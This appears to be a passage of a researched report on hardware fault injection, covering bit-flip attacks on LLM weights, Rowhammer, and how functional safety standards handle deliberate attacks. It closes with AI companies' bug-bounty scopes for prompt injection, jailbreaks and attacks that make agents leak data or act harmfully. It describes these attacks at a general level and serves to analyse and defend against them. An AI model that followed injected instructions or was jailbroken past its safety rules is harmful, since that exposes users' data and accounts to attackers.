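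The search requires a copy of the model, but many models are public. An attacker can also search one model and attack another. In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) chose 64 bits in Llama-2-7B. They then flipped the bits at the same positions, one at a time, in three models that other developers had built from Llama-2-7B to answer questions about images. Each of the 64 flips reduced accuracy by at least half, even though these models' weights may differ from Llama-2-7B's.

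All these researchers flipped the bits in software, so their results show how much damage a chosen flip can do, but not whether an attacker could cause it in a real computer's memory.

### When probability still matters

Probability matters again if each try takes a long time. After *Bit-Flip Attack*, researchers designed networks to survive more flips, including the one in *RA-BNN* (2021). That paper cites an attack on well-protected memory that needed about 95 hours to flip 91 bits. At that rate, 5,000 flips would take about seven months, and the paper treats a network that survives that many as practically safe.

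Liu and Chen's own defence also makes the attack harder. It transforms the weights so that each original weight is spread over many stored numbers. To recreate the fatal one-bit error in Llama-2-7B, an attacker would have to change 12,197 bits, though a different attack might need fewer. The time needed to flip each bit can also fall quickly, as it did on graphics cards with GPUThor.

A failed try may also end the attack, by destroying the target or alerting its owner. If each try has probability p of succeeding and q of ending the attack this way, the attacker succeeds before being stopped with probability p ÷ (p + q), the same formula as for the Java attack. With p = 0.0001 and q = 0.01, that is about 1%, no matter how long the attacker is willing to wait. Similarly, a bank card that locks after three wrong PINs gives a thief only a 0.03% chance of guessing a random four-digit PIN.

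Such a limit works only if the attacker cannot remove it. The Xbox 360 stopped trying to boot after five failed starts, until hackers reprogrammed the chip that enforced the limit. And an attacker who doesn't care which machines are compromised may be satisfied with a 1% success rate, since 10,000 targets would yield about 100 successes.

Detecting an attack is not always enough to stop it. Seaborn and Dullien could recognise aggressive hammering from a sudden rise in cache misses (times when the processor had to fetch data from main memory), even while the machine was under heavy load. But they did not know how common false alarms would be or how the computer should respond to an alarm, and they thought attackers could probably adapt.

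Retrying doesn't help an attacker when there is no useful fault they can trigger. About half of the laptops that Seaborn and Dullien tested had bit flips, so an attacker who picks one of them at random has about a 50% chance of getting a vulnerable one. If that laptop's memory can't flip, every attempt on it will fail. The retry formula applies only when each attempt has an independent chance of success, so it can't be used with the 50% figure, which is an average over different machines.

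Some neural networks also have few bits worth attacking. Wang and colleagues tried 320 candidate flips in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, taking 64 from each of five search methods. Of these, 315 reduced the model's accuracy by less than 10%, and three reduced it by at least half. Guo and colleagues ran 14 tests that allowed changes only to 8-bit weights, and in three of them no single flip was enough.

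Even if a model has a fatal bit, a Rowhammer attacker can flip it only by getting it into a weak memory cell. If the attacker can move data only in whole pages of 4 KB, or 32,768 bits, they need a page of memory with a weak cell at the same position as the fatal bit. The GPUHammer attack found about 16 weak cells per gigabyte on an RTX A6000 graphics card. If these are spread evenly, a given gigabyte has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of containing one in the right position. With the 114,488 per gigabyte that GPUThor found, it would contain three or four on average. The cell must also flip in the direction the attacker needs, which would roughly halve both figures.

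## Why did safety standards leave attackers out, and when did they let them in?

Engineers who design brakes, railway signals and chemical plants work to standards that set formal limits on failure rates. These standards cover functional safety, which depends on equipment working correctly, such as a valve that must close when a reactor overheats. The general standard is the International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 61508, and the car, railway and process industries have adapted its methods in their own standards. For a long time, these standards dealt almost entirely with accidents.

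### Random and systematic failures

IEC 61508 divides failures into two classes. One is random hardware failure, which EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, defines as a failure that occurs at a random time through degradation of the hardware. Nobody can predict when a particular relay will fail, but thousands of relays fail at a fairly steady rate, so the standard can set a numerical limit on such failures. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) also counts bit flips from radiation as random.

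A systematic failure has a definite cause, and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or something similar can remove it. This definition comes from the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 (Part 4, clause 3.6.6), and ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) reproduces it. Software bugs are systematic failures. If a program mishandles a speed of exactly zero, every copy will do so every time. ISO 26262, the standard for cars, covers both random and systematic failures for hardware but only systematic failures for software.

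In general, nobody can calculate the probability of a systematic failure, according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the standard's next edition. The standard therefore regulates how engineers work by prescribing methods for design, review and testing. These methods become more rigorous as the required level of safety rises (*Controls and Machine Protection Systems*, 2016).

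### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels, or SILs. For a safety function that works continuously or that the equipment needs often, each level has a band of permitted dangerous failures per hour:

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | In FIT | Average time to a failure at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 11 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 100 to 1,000 | 114 years |
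| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 to 100 | 1,140 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 1 to 10 | 11,400 years |

Hourly failure rates make less sense for a function that the equipment rarely needs, such as an emergency shutdown. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) notes that the standard limits the probability of failure per use for such functions.

Suppose a speed limiter on an industrial centrifuge must meet SIL 2. The combined dangerous failure rate of its parts must then be below 1,000 FIT. If the speed sensor contributes 250 FIT, the controller 400 and the brake 200, the total is 850 FIT, or one dangerous failure in about 134 years. The designer could add a self-test that catches 90% of the controller's dangerous failures and stops the machine safely. Only 40 of the controller's 400 FIT would then count, and the total would fall to 490. SIL 3 requires less than 100, so the sensor and the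 brake would have to improve as well.

This budget covers only random failures. To claim SIL 2, the designer must also follow the prescribed methods for avoiding systematic failures. IEC then lets the designer claim that the function meets its numerical target, even though nobody has measured them.

### Where a deliberate fault belongs

Suppose an attacker glitches the centrifuge's controller so that it skips the instruction that compares the speed with the limit. Nothing in the chip has degraded, and the attacker chose the moment, so this is not a random hardware failure. The attack also doesn't depend on a design error in the ordinary sense, because the chip works correctly at every voltage its maker specifies and the program has no bug.

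The attack also has no rate that the designer could enter in the budget. There might be no attacks for ten years, but once someone publishes a working method, every centrifuge of that model could fail in the same week. In *IEC 61508 and cybersecurity*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Bishop (2015) pointed out that the likelihood of random events is fairly constant, while the likelihood of deliberate ones varies and is hard to quantify. New kinds of attack also keep appearing against a system that hasn't changed. In *Fault, Failure and Reliability Again (short)*, Thomas (2015) asked what this means for a safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough. If the probability of a catastrophe depends mostly on how much someone wants to cause it, evidence of careful development does much less to show that the system is safe.

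Others could reply that susceptibility to attack is itself a systematic fault. The definition supports them because it requires a definite cause that a design change would remove, but doesn't require anyone to have made a mistake. Rowhammer fits the definition well, since many of its flips are repeatable and a better memory design can prevent them. Security measures are also often similar to those engineers already use against systematic failures, according to *Cyber-security meets functional safety*, by the consultancy Risktec.

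None of the security clauses discussed below states this position explicitly. IEC 61508 comes closest. It requires a hazard analysis to cover malevolent action, along with fault conditions and foreseeable misuse, but doesn't assign malevolent action to either class of failure.

Calling a vulnerability a systematic fault correctly implies that the remedy is to change the design, but it also brings in a numerical claim about failure rates. The prescribed methods are based on industry's practical experience, mostly with honest mistakes, so an engineer who has followed them all has no basis for claiming that attackers will cause less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

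### Why safety and security stayed apart

International safety standards left attackers out partly because of how they assess risk. They follow ISO/IEC Guide 51, under which analysts estimate how severe a harm would be and how likely it is. A chapter titled *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* shows how an intruder can invalidate such an estimate. Experience may suggest that a chemical reactor will overheat no more than once a year. If an intruder makes it overheat every day, its materials may wear out so fast that the safety analysis no longer holds. The intruder might also disable the safety function that should respond to the heat.

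There may also have been commercial reasons. *Fault, Failure and Reliability Again (short)* (Ricque, 2015), by a programme manager at the defence company Sagem, describes strong efforts to keep safety and security separate in IEC 61508, "probably for legal and liability issues". Ricque offered this explanation as a guess and gave no evidence for it. He also wrote that safety analysis has two dimensions, probability and consequence, and that security adds the attacker as a third.

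Keeping safety and security separate is reasonable if someone covers both, but a safety document may assume that the security work has been adequate. A safety specification from the OPC Foundation, an industrial communications group, requires an analysis of threats to the finished system but describes no measures against attack. Its compliance tests leave out security because the specification assumes that the underlying mechanisms are already secure enough. *Integrating Functional Safety and Cybersecurity* (2025), from Britain's standards body, BSI, warns against the similar assumption that approving a system's safety also approves its security.

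### Industrial plants

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 contains a few clauses on security, which *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* collects:

- **Part 1, clause 1.2(m)** excludes requirements for security policies and services.
- **Part 1, clause 7.4.2.3** requires engineers to identify hazards under all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including "malevolent or unauthorised action". If they find a foreseeable security threat, they "should" analyse it.
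- **Part 1, clause 7.5.2.2** adds that they "should" then analyse the system's vulnerabilities in order to specify security requirements.
- **Part 3, clause D.2.4(m)** asks for the safety manual to describe any security measures that the software's developers have taken.

In a standard, "shall" marks an obligation and "should" a recommendation. The standard therefore required engineers to consider attackers when they listed hazards, but only recommended the analyses that would lead to a defence. Part 2, which covers hardware, does not mention security. A designer who adds error-correcting memory or a voltage monitor to comply with Part 2 has to consider only accidental faults.

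The 2010 edition refers readers to a separate series, IEC 62443, for guidance on the security of industrial control systems. The process industry's safety standard, IEC 61511-1, went further in 2016. Clause 8.2.4 requires engineers to assess the security risks to safety systems, including intentional attacks on the hardware, and clause 11.2.12 requires a design that can withstand the risks they identify. Read literally, these clauses cover fault injection. Processing Magazine's *Silent failure* (2026) reported that plants still commonly treated the assessment as a job for the IT department.

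The chapter on these clauses judges both standards inadequate. It concludes that neither standard's requirements would eliminate any of the weaknesses that the research institute Chatham House found at nuclear power plants in 2015, such as operators charging phones from USB ports in the control room and devices that still had their factory passwords. It leaves the detailed comparison "to the reader as an exercise". The conclusion is fair to IEC 61508, which requires no specific security measure, but it seems a little harsh on IEC 61511, since a proper assessment under clause 8.2.4 should find a factory password.

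In 2019 the IEC published IEC TR 63069, *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation*, a technical report that recommends how to engineer safety and security together over a system's life. Clause 7.4 deals with malevolent and unauthorised actions. As a technical report, it gives guidance but imposes no requirements. The IEC is now turning it into a technical specification, which Belliardi (2026), in *IEC TC 65 Industrial-process measurement, control and automation*, calls "a challenge by itself". Belliardi is secretary of the responsible committee but was giving a personal view. For machinery, IEC TS 63074 (IEC, 2023) identifies which parts of IEC 62443 matter to safety controls.

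### Cars

The 2011 edition of ISO 26262 did not mention security. The 2018 edition requires companies to maintain communication between their functional safety and cybersecurity staff, and an annex gives guidance on how the two subjects interact. A separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), covers cybersecurity in detail.

ISO/SAE 21434 avoids the problem of the missing failure rate because engineers using it rate a risk by an attack's impact and feasibility, not by how often attacks occur. One common way to rate feasibility is by how much time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment an attacker would need. If somebody publishes a cheap tool for glitching a car's brake controller, the attack becomes more feasible and its risk rating should rise, even though the controller's failure rate in FIT stays the same.

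UN Regulation 155 made security compulsory by requiring a car maker to show that it manages cybersecurity risks before it can get approval for a vehicle type. According to the security company NCC Group (2025), the UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted the rules in June 2020, they took effect in January 2021, and in the EU they became mandatory for new vehicle types in July 2022 and for all new vehicles in July 2024.

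### The next edition of IEC 61508

In the 2015 discussion, Thomas asked whether IEC 61508 needed an update to cover the interaction between safety and security, and whether one was planned. Peter Ladkin, who was leading an informal group on the subject, answered yes to both. More than eleven years later, the 2010 edition is still in force. Voting on the final text of Part 1 of the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* lists the new edition as expected in early 2027.

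The new text largely keeps the division between safety and security standards but makes it clearer. The scope of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) limits requirements on malevolent action to the hazard and risk analysis, in clause 7.4.2.3, the same clause as in 2010. The 2025 draft added that protective measures are "essential" in every relevant phase of the system's life if an assessment finds a foreseeable cybersecurity risk. Engineers still have to turn to IEC 62443 and other security standards for the measures themselves.

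### AI in safety functions

Functional safety standards have mostly not covered AI, and some forbid it. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 report, offers guidance on using AI and sorts the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop Class I under existing safety standards. Class II requires additional methods, and no adequate methods exist yet for Class III. The 2025 draft of IEC 61508 applies to Class I software, and to Class II software that also meets ISO/IEC TS 22440, a planned series that will succeed TR 5469. The draft does not cover Class III software.

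TR 5469 treats errors in a model's behaviour largely as systematic failures and extends the usual list of measures against them. It needs the extra measures because a trained model's behaviour comes more from data than from a specification, so a reviewer has less to check it against. Clause 8.5 covers malicious inputs, and clause 9.4.4 covers random hardware failures. An attacker who flips chosen bits in a network's weights falls under neither, though clause 10.3.5, on protecting a model's data and parameters, would be a natural place to address the threat.

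For cars, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (PAS 8800, 2024) lists three sources of dangerous behaviour in AI: random hardware errors, systematic errors and "output insufficiencies". In an output insufficiency, the model runs as its developers built it but its answer isn't good enough. This category builds on ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without any malfunction. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) illustrates the distinctions with a car's sensors. Gradual loss of sensitivity is a random hardware failure, a firmware crash is systematic, and trouble seeing through airborne particles is a performance limitation. If a car used a language model, a hallucination would probably count as an output insufficiency.

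The scope of PAS 8800 does not mention attackers, and ISO leaves hazard analysis to other standards. This gap matters because an attacker can exploit an output insufficiency without causing any fault. Wooderson, Ward and Nakanishi (2025), in *The Interaction between "Artificial Intelligence" and "the Safety and Security of Cyber Physical Systems"*, describe small stickers that change how an image-recognition system reads a road sign. The same weakness in the model would be a safety matter under ISO 21448 if mud caused the misreading, but it is a security matter under ISO/SAE 21434 when someone places the stickers on purpose. A safety team might accept the weakness because mud almost never forms the right pattern, even though an attacker can print it.

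Later work on these documents only partly closes this gap. In March 2026 ISO abandoned a proposal for a second part of PAS 8800, whose scope listed the same three sources of error. According to BSI, Part 3 of the TS 22440 series will include general considerations on how security threats can affect an AI system's safety. But Part 3 contains examples, and the requirements will be in Part 1. The abstract of Part 1 in *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards body DIN, does not mention security threats. The comment period on Part 3 closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence*.

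Standards for the security of AI itself are further behind. In August 2025 Wooderson and colleagues described them as in the early stages of development. In May 2026 Belliardi considered this work more urgent than the safety work for factories that rely heavily on AI. He also warned that some incidents may be impossible to reproduce, because a model may give different outputs for the same input. Safety engineers need to reproduce a failure to find its systematic cause, and security teams usually want to reproduce a reported vulnerability before they accept the report.

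## Who knew about these faults, and why did security reviewers not hear of them?

When Seaborn and Dullien used Rowhammer to take over a Linux computer in March 2015, parts of the industry had known about the effect for nearly three years. Intel had designed defences, a new memory standard provided for them, and at least one company was selling a detector. Much of this was public, but almost all of it treated Rowhammer as a cause of corrupted data, not as a way to attack a computer.

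### What the industry knew before 2015

Intel applied for a patent on a Rowhammer defence on 30 June 2012. *Row hammer refresh command* (Bains, Halbert and colleagues, 2016) explains that some DDR3 systems were failing intermittently under heavy workloads, and that researchers had traced the failures to repeated access to a single row. In one generation of chips, 550,000 accesses within a 64-millisecond refresh interval were very likely to corrupt the next row. That is about two-fifths of the maximum, since about 1.35 million accesses fit into the interval at 47 nanoseconds each. In Intel's design, the memory controller signals to the chip which row is under heavy use, and the chip refreshes the "victim" rows beside it.

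In a related application first filed in November 2012, *Row hammer monitoring based on stored row hammer threshold value*, Bains and Halbert (2016) pointed out that controllers and memory chips usually come from different companies, and that the safe number of accesses varies between manufacturers and even between batches. They proposed storing this limit in the memory itself, for instance as a three-bit code for values from 100,000 to 500,000.

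Both ideas appear in LPDDR4, a low-power memory standard that was new when Seaborn and Dullien wrote. It has a command for refreshing a row's neighbours and a field for the maximum number of activations. The standard uses the term "victim row" but never "rowhammer", so a search for that name would have missed it.

*Techniques for probabilistic dynamic random access memory row repair* (Crawford, Morris and colleagues, 2016) describes a third Intel design, which dates from March 2013. The controller refreshes a row's neighbours after randomly chosen activations, on average one in every P. It sets P to meet a target of less than 1 FIT, meaning that fewer than one dangerous sequence gets through per billion hours.

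The patent calculates this for eight memory modules under the heaviest possible continuous hammering. If a row withstands 250,000 activations, P = 4,096 gives 0.000015 FIT. If it withstands only 125,000, the same P gives 265 million FIT, or a miss about every four hours, and the controller has to lower P to 2,048. The calculation suits a security defence, because an attacker would hammer as hard as possible. But the patent introduces Rowhammer as one of the reliability issues that come with smaller memory cells, and it measures success as a failure rate.

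In *The Known Failure Mechanism in DDR3 memory called "Row Hammer"*, Barbara Aichinger, co-founder of the test-equipment company FuturePlus Systems, collected other signs that the industry knew, including an IBM firmware update and a 2014 presentation in which Samsung promoted its new memory's Rowhammer protection to investors. Some data centres had run into the problem, and a few had begun to clear memory, check each page for stray 1s before using it, and retire any page that had them. Yet Aichinger found the subject "curiously" absent from the minutes of JEDEC, the memory industry's standards body, and concluded that the problem was real but not well known. FuturePlus sold a Rowhammer detector, so Aichinger had a commercial reason to raise the alarm, but she warned only of data corruption and suspected that the cause was ordinary software that keeps checking a shared value in memory.

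Computer makers may also have been distributing partial fixes. Seaborn and Dullien wondered whether BIOS updates had silently changed the memory settings. On one laptop, an update raised the time to a bit flip from under five minutes to almost 40, which suggests that at least one update had. They did not test updates on other laptops, so their experiment doesn't show how many makers had done the same.

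Academic researchers had also been studying these faults since 2012. Mutlu (2023) recalls in *Retrospective* that he and three students spent that summer at Intel, when their group began the measurements behind the 2014 study of 129 modules. They submitted a paper in May 2013, but the conference rejected it. A second conference accepted a stronger version for 2014, although two of its six reviewers still wanted to reject it.

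### How the knowledge stayed with reliability engineers

Seaborn and Dullien suggested that vendors "may have considered rowhammer to be only a reliability issue" and assumed that it was too hard to exploit. They inferred this from the provisions in LPDDR4 and the scarcity of public discussion of security, without an account from inside a memory company. The failure-rate target in Intel's patent only partly supports their inference, because a patent has no need to discuss attacks.

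Manufacturers usually disclose hardware defects in a list of errata for each processor. In its guide, quoted in lecture slides from MIT, AMD says its descriptions are "designed to assist system and software designers". These readers need to know when the chip misbehaves and how to avoid the problem. *Remote Code Execution through Intel CPU Bugs*, by Kaspersky and Chang, reproduces an Intel erratum warning that two processor cores writing to the same page of memory may cause "unpredictable system behavior". An operating system developer can install the workaround without knowing more, but a security reviewer would have to find out whether the unpredictable behaviour includes writing to somebody else's page.

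Manufacturers also shared some details only with selected companies. Theo de Raadt, founder of the OpenBSD operating system, complained in 2007 that Intel gave detailed fixes only to BIOS vendors and large operating system groups, according to LinuxReviews' *Theo de Raadt on the Intel Core 2 Jun 27, 2007*. Ordinary patent confidentiality was enough to delay news of Rowhammer. Intel's first patent application on it became public on 2 January 2014, 18 months after filing. Confidentiality explains less of why reviewers did not hear about Rowhammer after that date, and anyone could download the LPDDR4 standard after a free registration.

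A division of labour probably mattered more. The people who saw the failures were responsible for keeping machines running, so they refreshed memory more often or retired bad pages. Once the errors stopped, they had no obvious reason to consult a security team. This explanation fits the known responses, but the evidence is circumstantial because the companies have not published their internal discussions.

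Security catalogues gave reviewers little help. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which classifies mistakes that lead to vulnerabilities, covered only software until February 2020, when version 4.0 added hardware weaknesses. That was almost five years after the first Rowhammer attacks and more than 24 years after pay-TV hackers began glitching smartcards.

Individual hardware flaws could be recorded earlier in CVE, a separate list that gives each known vulnerability a number. NIST's copy of one CVE entry lists an Intel errata document and a message by de Raadt among its sources. But somebody first had to argue that the defect was a security problem. Even the CVE number that resulted from Seaborn and Dullien's work was for a software change, Google's ban on the cache-clearing instruction in Native Client.

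### The dispute over Intel's errata

De Raadt made that argument about Intel's Core 2 processors in a message to an OpenBSD mailing list on 27 June 2007. He called the processors "buggy as hell" and wrote that ordinary programs would certainly be able to exploit some of the bugs. In a copy on the Full Disclosure mailing list, he estimated that 20 to 30 bugs were potentially exploitable and that operating systems could not work around them. He said he would bet "a lot of money" that at least two or three really were exploitable.

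De Raadt did not claim to know of an actual attack, according to CRN's *Are Intel Core 2 Chips a Security Threat?*. Intel replied that it tested its processors rigorously and had published errata since 1994. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, said that practically all processors have errata. An unnamed university researcher thought de Raadt might be overreacting, and described an erratum that could freeze a processor completely but had occurred only in simulation. LinuxDevices' *Core 2 Duo alleged to have "non-fixable" bugs* (2007) quotes Intel citing its "well-known errata communication process", which did not answer de Raadt's complaint that the process understated the danger. Processor bugs had long been a nuisance for operating system developers, but eWeek's *CPU Bugs, Patches and Vulnerability* called the security angle relatively new.

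A year later, the Russian researcher Kris Kaspersky promised to demonstrate attacks through Intel CPU bugs at a conference in Malaysia that October. TechPowerUp (2008) quotes his plan to "show real working code" and make it public. Endeavor Security, which paid for the research, said in its announcement, *Remote Code Execution Through Intel CPU Bugs* (2008), that some bugs gave attackers full control of a machine.

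Before the talk, Kaspersky told Computerworld that Intel had informed him it had fixed two critical flaws. Intel did not immediately confirm this. Kaspersky also said that people in the industry had asked him to withhold the essential parts of his code, and that he had agreed. The slides for the talk say only that the demonstrations will not be public, "for some reasons".

The slides describe how an erratum might help an attacker. A program with a bug that makes it copy at least two gigabytes into a small buffer would normally crash when the copy reached forbidden memory. If a processor bug stopped the copy early, the copy might overwrite just the stored address that determines where the program continues, and the attacker could take over. But the errata on the slides don't match this account. The one about copying can make the processor repeat part of the copy, and those that mention stopping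 early are about other instructions, such as comparing and searching.

The dispute therefore ended without a public demonstration. Kaspersky and Chang said their code came from existing malware, but they released neither the code nor the malware. Endeavor Security sold attack signatures for network defences. De Raadt may still have been right about two or three bugs, because his opponents had not shown that the errata were harmless and Intel's published descriptions were too brief for outsiders to check.

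### How many errata are exploitable?

De Raadt's estimate was a guess, but it gives an idea of scale. Kaspersky and Chang counted about 119 errata for the Core 2 Duo, so 20 to 30 would be 17–25% of the total, and two or three would be about 2%.

A proper count would need a much larger collection, such as *RemembERR*, a database of every publicly available erratum for Intel Core and AMD processors from 2008 to 2022. Merging duplicates reduced its 2,563 entries to 1,128. The proportion that has proved exploitable is unknown. Even 1% would be about 11 usable flaws, and an attacker would need only one that worked on the target's processor.

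The answer also depends on what counts as an attack. According to one Intel erratum, certain short loops can hang the whole system under rare conditions. This is an annoyance for someone who runs such a program on a home computer, but a customer who could trigger the hang at will on a shared server could stop everyone else from using the machine.

### Did anyone have reason to expect an attack?

Perhaps engineers considered whether Rowhammer could be exploited and decided it was too hard. Seaborn and Dullien thought this likely, and it is compatible with calling the effect a reliability issue. But people who wrote exploits would have disagreed, because they knew about the 2003 attack on the Java virtual machine, and Project Zero had recently described how writing a single zero byte just past the end of a buffer could lead to root access. If engineers did make this judgement, they seem to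 have done so without consulting exploit writers, who were best able to correct it.

Another possibility is that vendors understood the danger and kept quiet because disclosure would be expensive. They could not repair chips already in use, and refreshing memory more often slows it down and uses more power. Intel's patents explained the fault in detail and Samsung mentioned it to investors, which suggests they were not hiding it. But this evidence is weak, because a patent has to describe the problem it solves and Samsung was advertising a new product.

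The commercial explanation is stronger for the years after 2015, because the problem was public knowledge by then. Memory makers advertised DDR4 chips as free of Rowhammer until researchers disproved this in 2020. According to Mutlu, SK Hynix and Samsung did not publish papers on the problem and their defences until 2023.

Several people saw the danger before there was an attack. The 2014 study warned that its test program might be developed into a way to take over a computer. That spring, Kim, Nair and Qureshi (2014), in *Architectural Support for Mitigating Row Hammering in DRAM Memories*, called Rowhammer a "security issue" as well as a reliability issue, because a malicious program could deliberately destroy another program's data. They thought this would take about ten lines of code. Seaborn and Dullien overlooked this paper when they wrote that they had seen only one public discussion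 of the security implications. In *Many DDR3 Modules Vulnerable To Bit Rot By a Simple Program*, a December 2014 post on the news site Slashdot, a reader named Pelam connected the new bit flips with the 2003 Java attack.

Some outsiders saw the danger within months of the first detailed publications. It was less obvious in 2012, when engineers were trying to explain intermittent crashes, and Kim, Nair and Qureshi predicted lost data rather than an attacker taking control of the machine. Judging only by the predictions that came true would also be misleading. In the Core 2 dispute, De Raadt was at least as confident as the people who warned about Rowhammer, but no public attack proved him right.

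Security staff could not have investigated every erratum as if it were Rowhammer. They could have asked whether an ordinary program can cause the fault repeatedly, and whether the fault changes data that the program is not permitted to change. By 2014 the answer to both questions was yes for Rowhammer, but for many of the Core 2 errata, nobody outside Intel knew enough to answer them.

### What had changed by 2026

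Hardware makers now publish many flaws in their products as security problems. AMD's *Security is a Priority* lists numbered bulletins with CVE entries, several dated 9 June 2026. AMD may also publish briefs about research that it believes does not affect its products. In February, AMD (2026) rated a flaw found by audits 8.7 out of 10 for severity because it could let a privileged attacker switch on a chip's debugging interface.

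Intel's *Breaking the Root of Trust* sorts five major hardware vulnerabilities from 2023 to 2025 by CWE category. It puts SinkClose, a flaw in AMD processors, mainly under improper input validation, which software reviewers had used as a category for years. The memory industry reorganised JEDEC's Rowhammer group after studies in 2020 showed that existing defences were inadequate, and the group published two white papers in 2021.

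Errata are still published separately from security bulletins. In November 2025, for example, AMD issued a revised errata guide for one family of processors (AMD, 2025). Someone still has to decide whether an erratum also needs a bulletin, and de Raadt and Intel disagreed about that kind of judgement in 2007.

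## Which AI flaws do companies refuse to treat as security bugs?

AI companies try to settle disputes like the one between de Raadt and Intel in advance, through the rules of their bug bounties, which pay outside researchers for reporting flaws. The rules set a scope, which is the list of flaws that qualify. A report outside that scope usually earns nothing and may never reach the company's security staff.

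### What 264 companies accept

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined how 264 AI companies handle reports of security flaws. They found no way to report a flaw at 96 of the companies (36%). About 40% ran a bug bounty, and the rest accepted reports without paying or just gave a contact address. Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies.

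Only seven companies reject AI reports altogether. A company whose policy doesn't mention AI flaws may still accept them. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, has no AI clause in its policy, but it has fixed a flaw that let attackers run their own code through prompt injection. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants text in something the model will read, such as a web page, and the model follows it as an instruction.

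The table shows how often companies that name a flaw put it in or out of scope:

| Flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a secret model) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules) | 3 | 8 | 27% |
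| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

Companies nearly always treat a flaw as a security bug if it gives someone unauthorized access to data or functions. They are much less likely to do so if it only affects the content of the model's answers.

These counts are so small that if one of the six companies that exclude hallucinations changed its policy, the share in scope would double from 14% to 29%. Piao and colleagues revised the paper in January 2026, but it still gives the share as 14% in one place and 17% in another. The 14% is one company in seven, and the 17% looks like one divided by the six exclusions. At least 257 of the 264 companies don't mention hallucinations, so the table can't show how most of the industry would treat a report of one.

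### The reasons companies give

Eight companies excluded AI flaws because they had too little demonstrable impact, which was the most common reason. Asana, which makes project-management software, excludes bugs with "no measurable security impact". Seven companies regarded the behaviour as expected, including the travel site Skyscanner, which called some issues "acceptable behavior from LLM models". Five said certain flaws were not reproducible, or in Meta's words "cannot consistently be reproduced". Four, including GitHub, accepted a low risk in exchange for convenience. Two considered some flaws impossible to patch, including OpenAI, which said they "cannot be fixed directly".

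Another reason Google gave for excluding jailbreaks is that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". This is persuasive for most chatbots, since a user who tricks one into being rude harms nobody else and crosses no security boundary. It is less persuasive if the chatbot explains how to make a weapon, or makes up a name that an attacker can register and exploit.

A behaviour can be expected and still be unsafe. Memory engineers had always expected DRAM cells to leak charge, and Rowhammer works by making them leak faster. The objection about impact is sounder, but it requires the company to consider what an attacker could do with the flaw, which the person who reports it may not know.

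### The rules at four large companies

Google (2023) published its first criteria for AI flaws in October 2023. A later copy of the rules, in Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, accepts a prompt injection if the victim can't see it and it changes the victim's account, but excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations in the user's own session. The reward depended on impact and probability, so a high-impact attack could earn up to $13,337 if its probability was high but only $1,337 if its probability was low. Google judged probability by what the attacker needed beforehand, such as a victim's ID, and whether the victim would notice. These factors are a better measure of danger than how often the fault occurs by accident.

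In October 2025 Google moved AI flaws into a separate bug bounty programme, announced in *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025). SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that it covers attacks that change a victim's account or data, leak sensitive information or steal a model's parameters. The top reward of $20,000 can rise to $30,000 with bonuses for quality and novelty. Hallucinations remain excluded, and Google wants users to report jailbreaks through its products' feedback function, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. SecurityWeek also lists prompt injection as out of scope, but an injection that made an AI system alter a victim's data would fall into the best-paid category, so Google seems to exclude prompt injection only when it has no such effect.

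OpenAI has separate programmes for security and safety. When the security programme launched in 2023, it excluded issues with the content of a model's answers unless they had an "additional directly verifiable security impact", according to the rules quoted by TechTarget. The safety programme, which OpenAI (2026) announced on 25 March, accepts some flaws that don't count as security vulnerabilities. These are mainly attacks on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks such as browsing or sending email. An attack qualifies if the attacker's text makes a victim's agent do something harmful or leak the victim's information. Jailbreaks are out of scope. OpenAI considers other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

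OpenAI's safety programme paid up to $7,500 at launch for severe and consistently reproducible flaws (SecurityWeek, *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*). In November 2026, OpenAI raised the top payout in its bug bounty to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

A jailbreak that earns nothing in OpenAI's public programme may earn a large reward in a private one. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got the model to answer ten dangerous questions about biology and chemistry. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for new jailbreaks that defeat its protections against questions about biological weapons, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Researchers must apply or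 be invited, and must sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic also has an ordinary security bounty, and Piao and colleagues quote the company as saying it will "actively seek any reports on model safety concerns".

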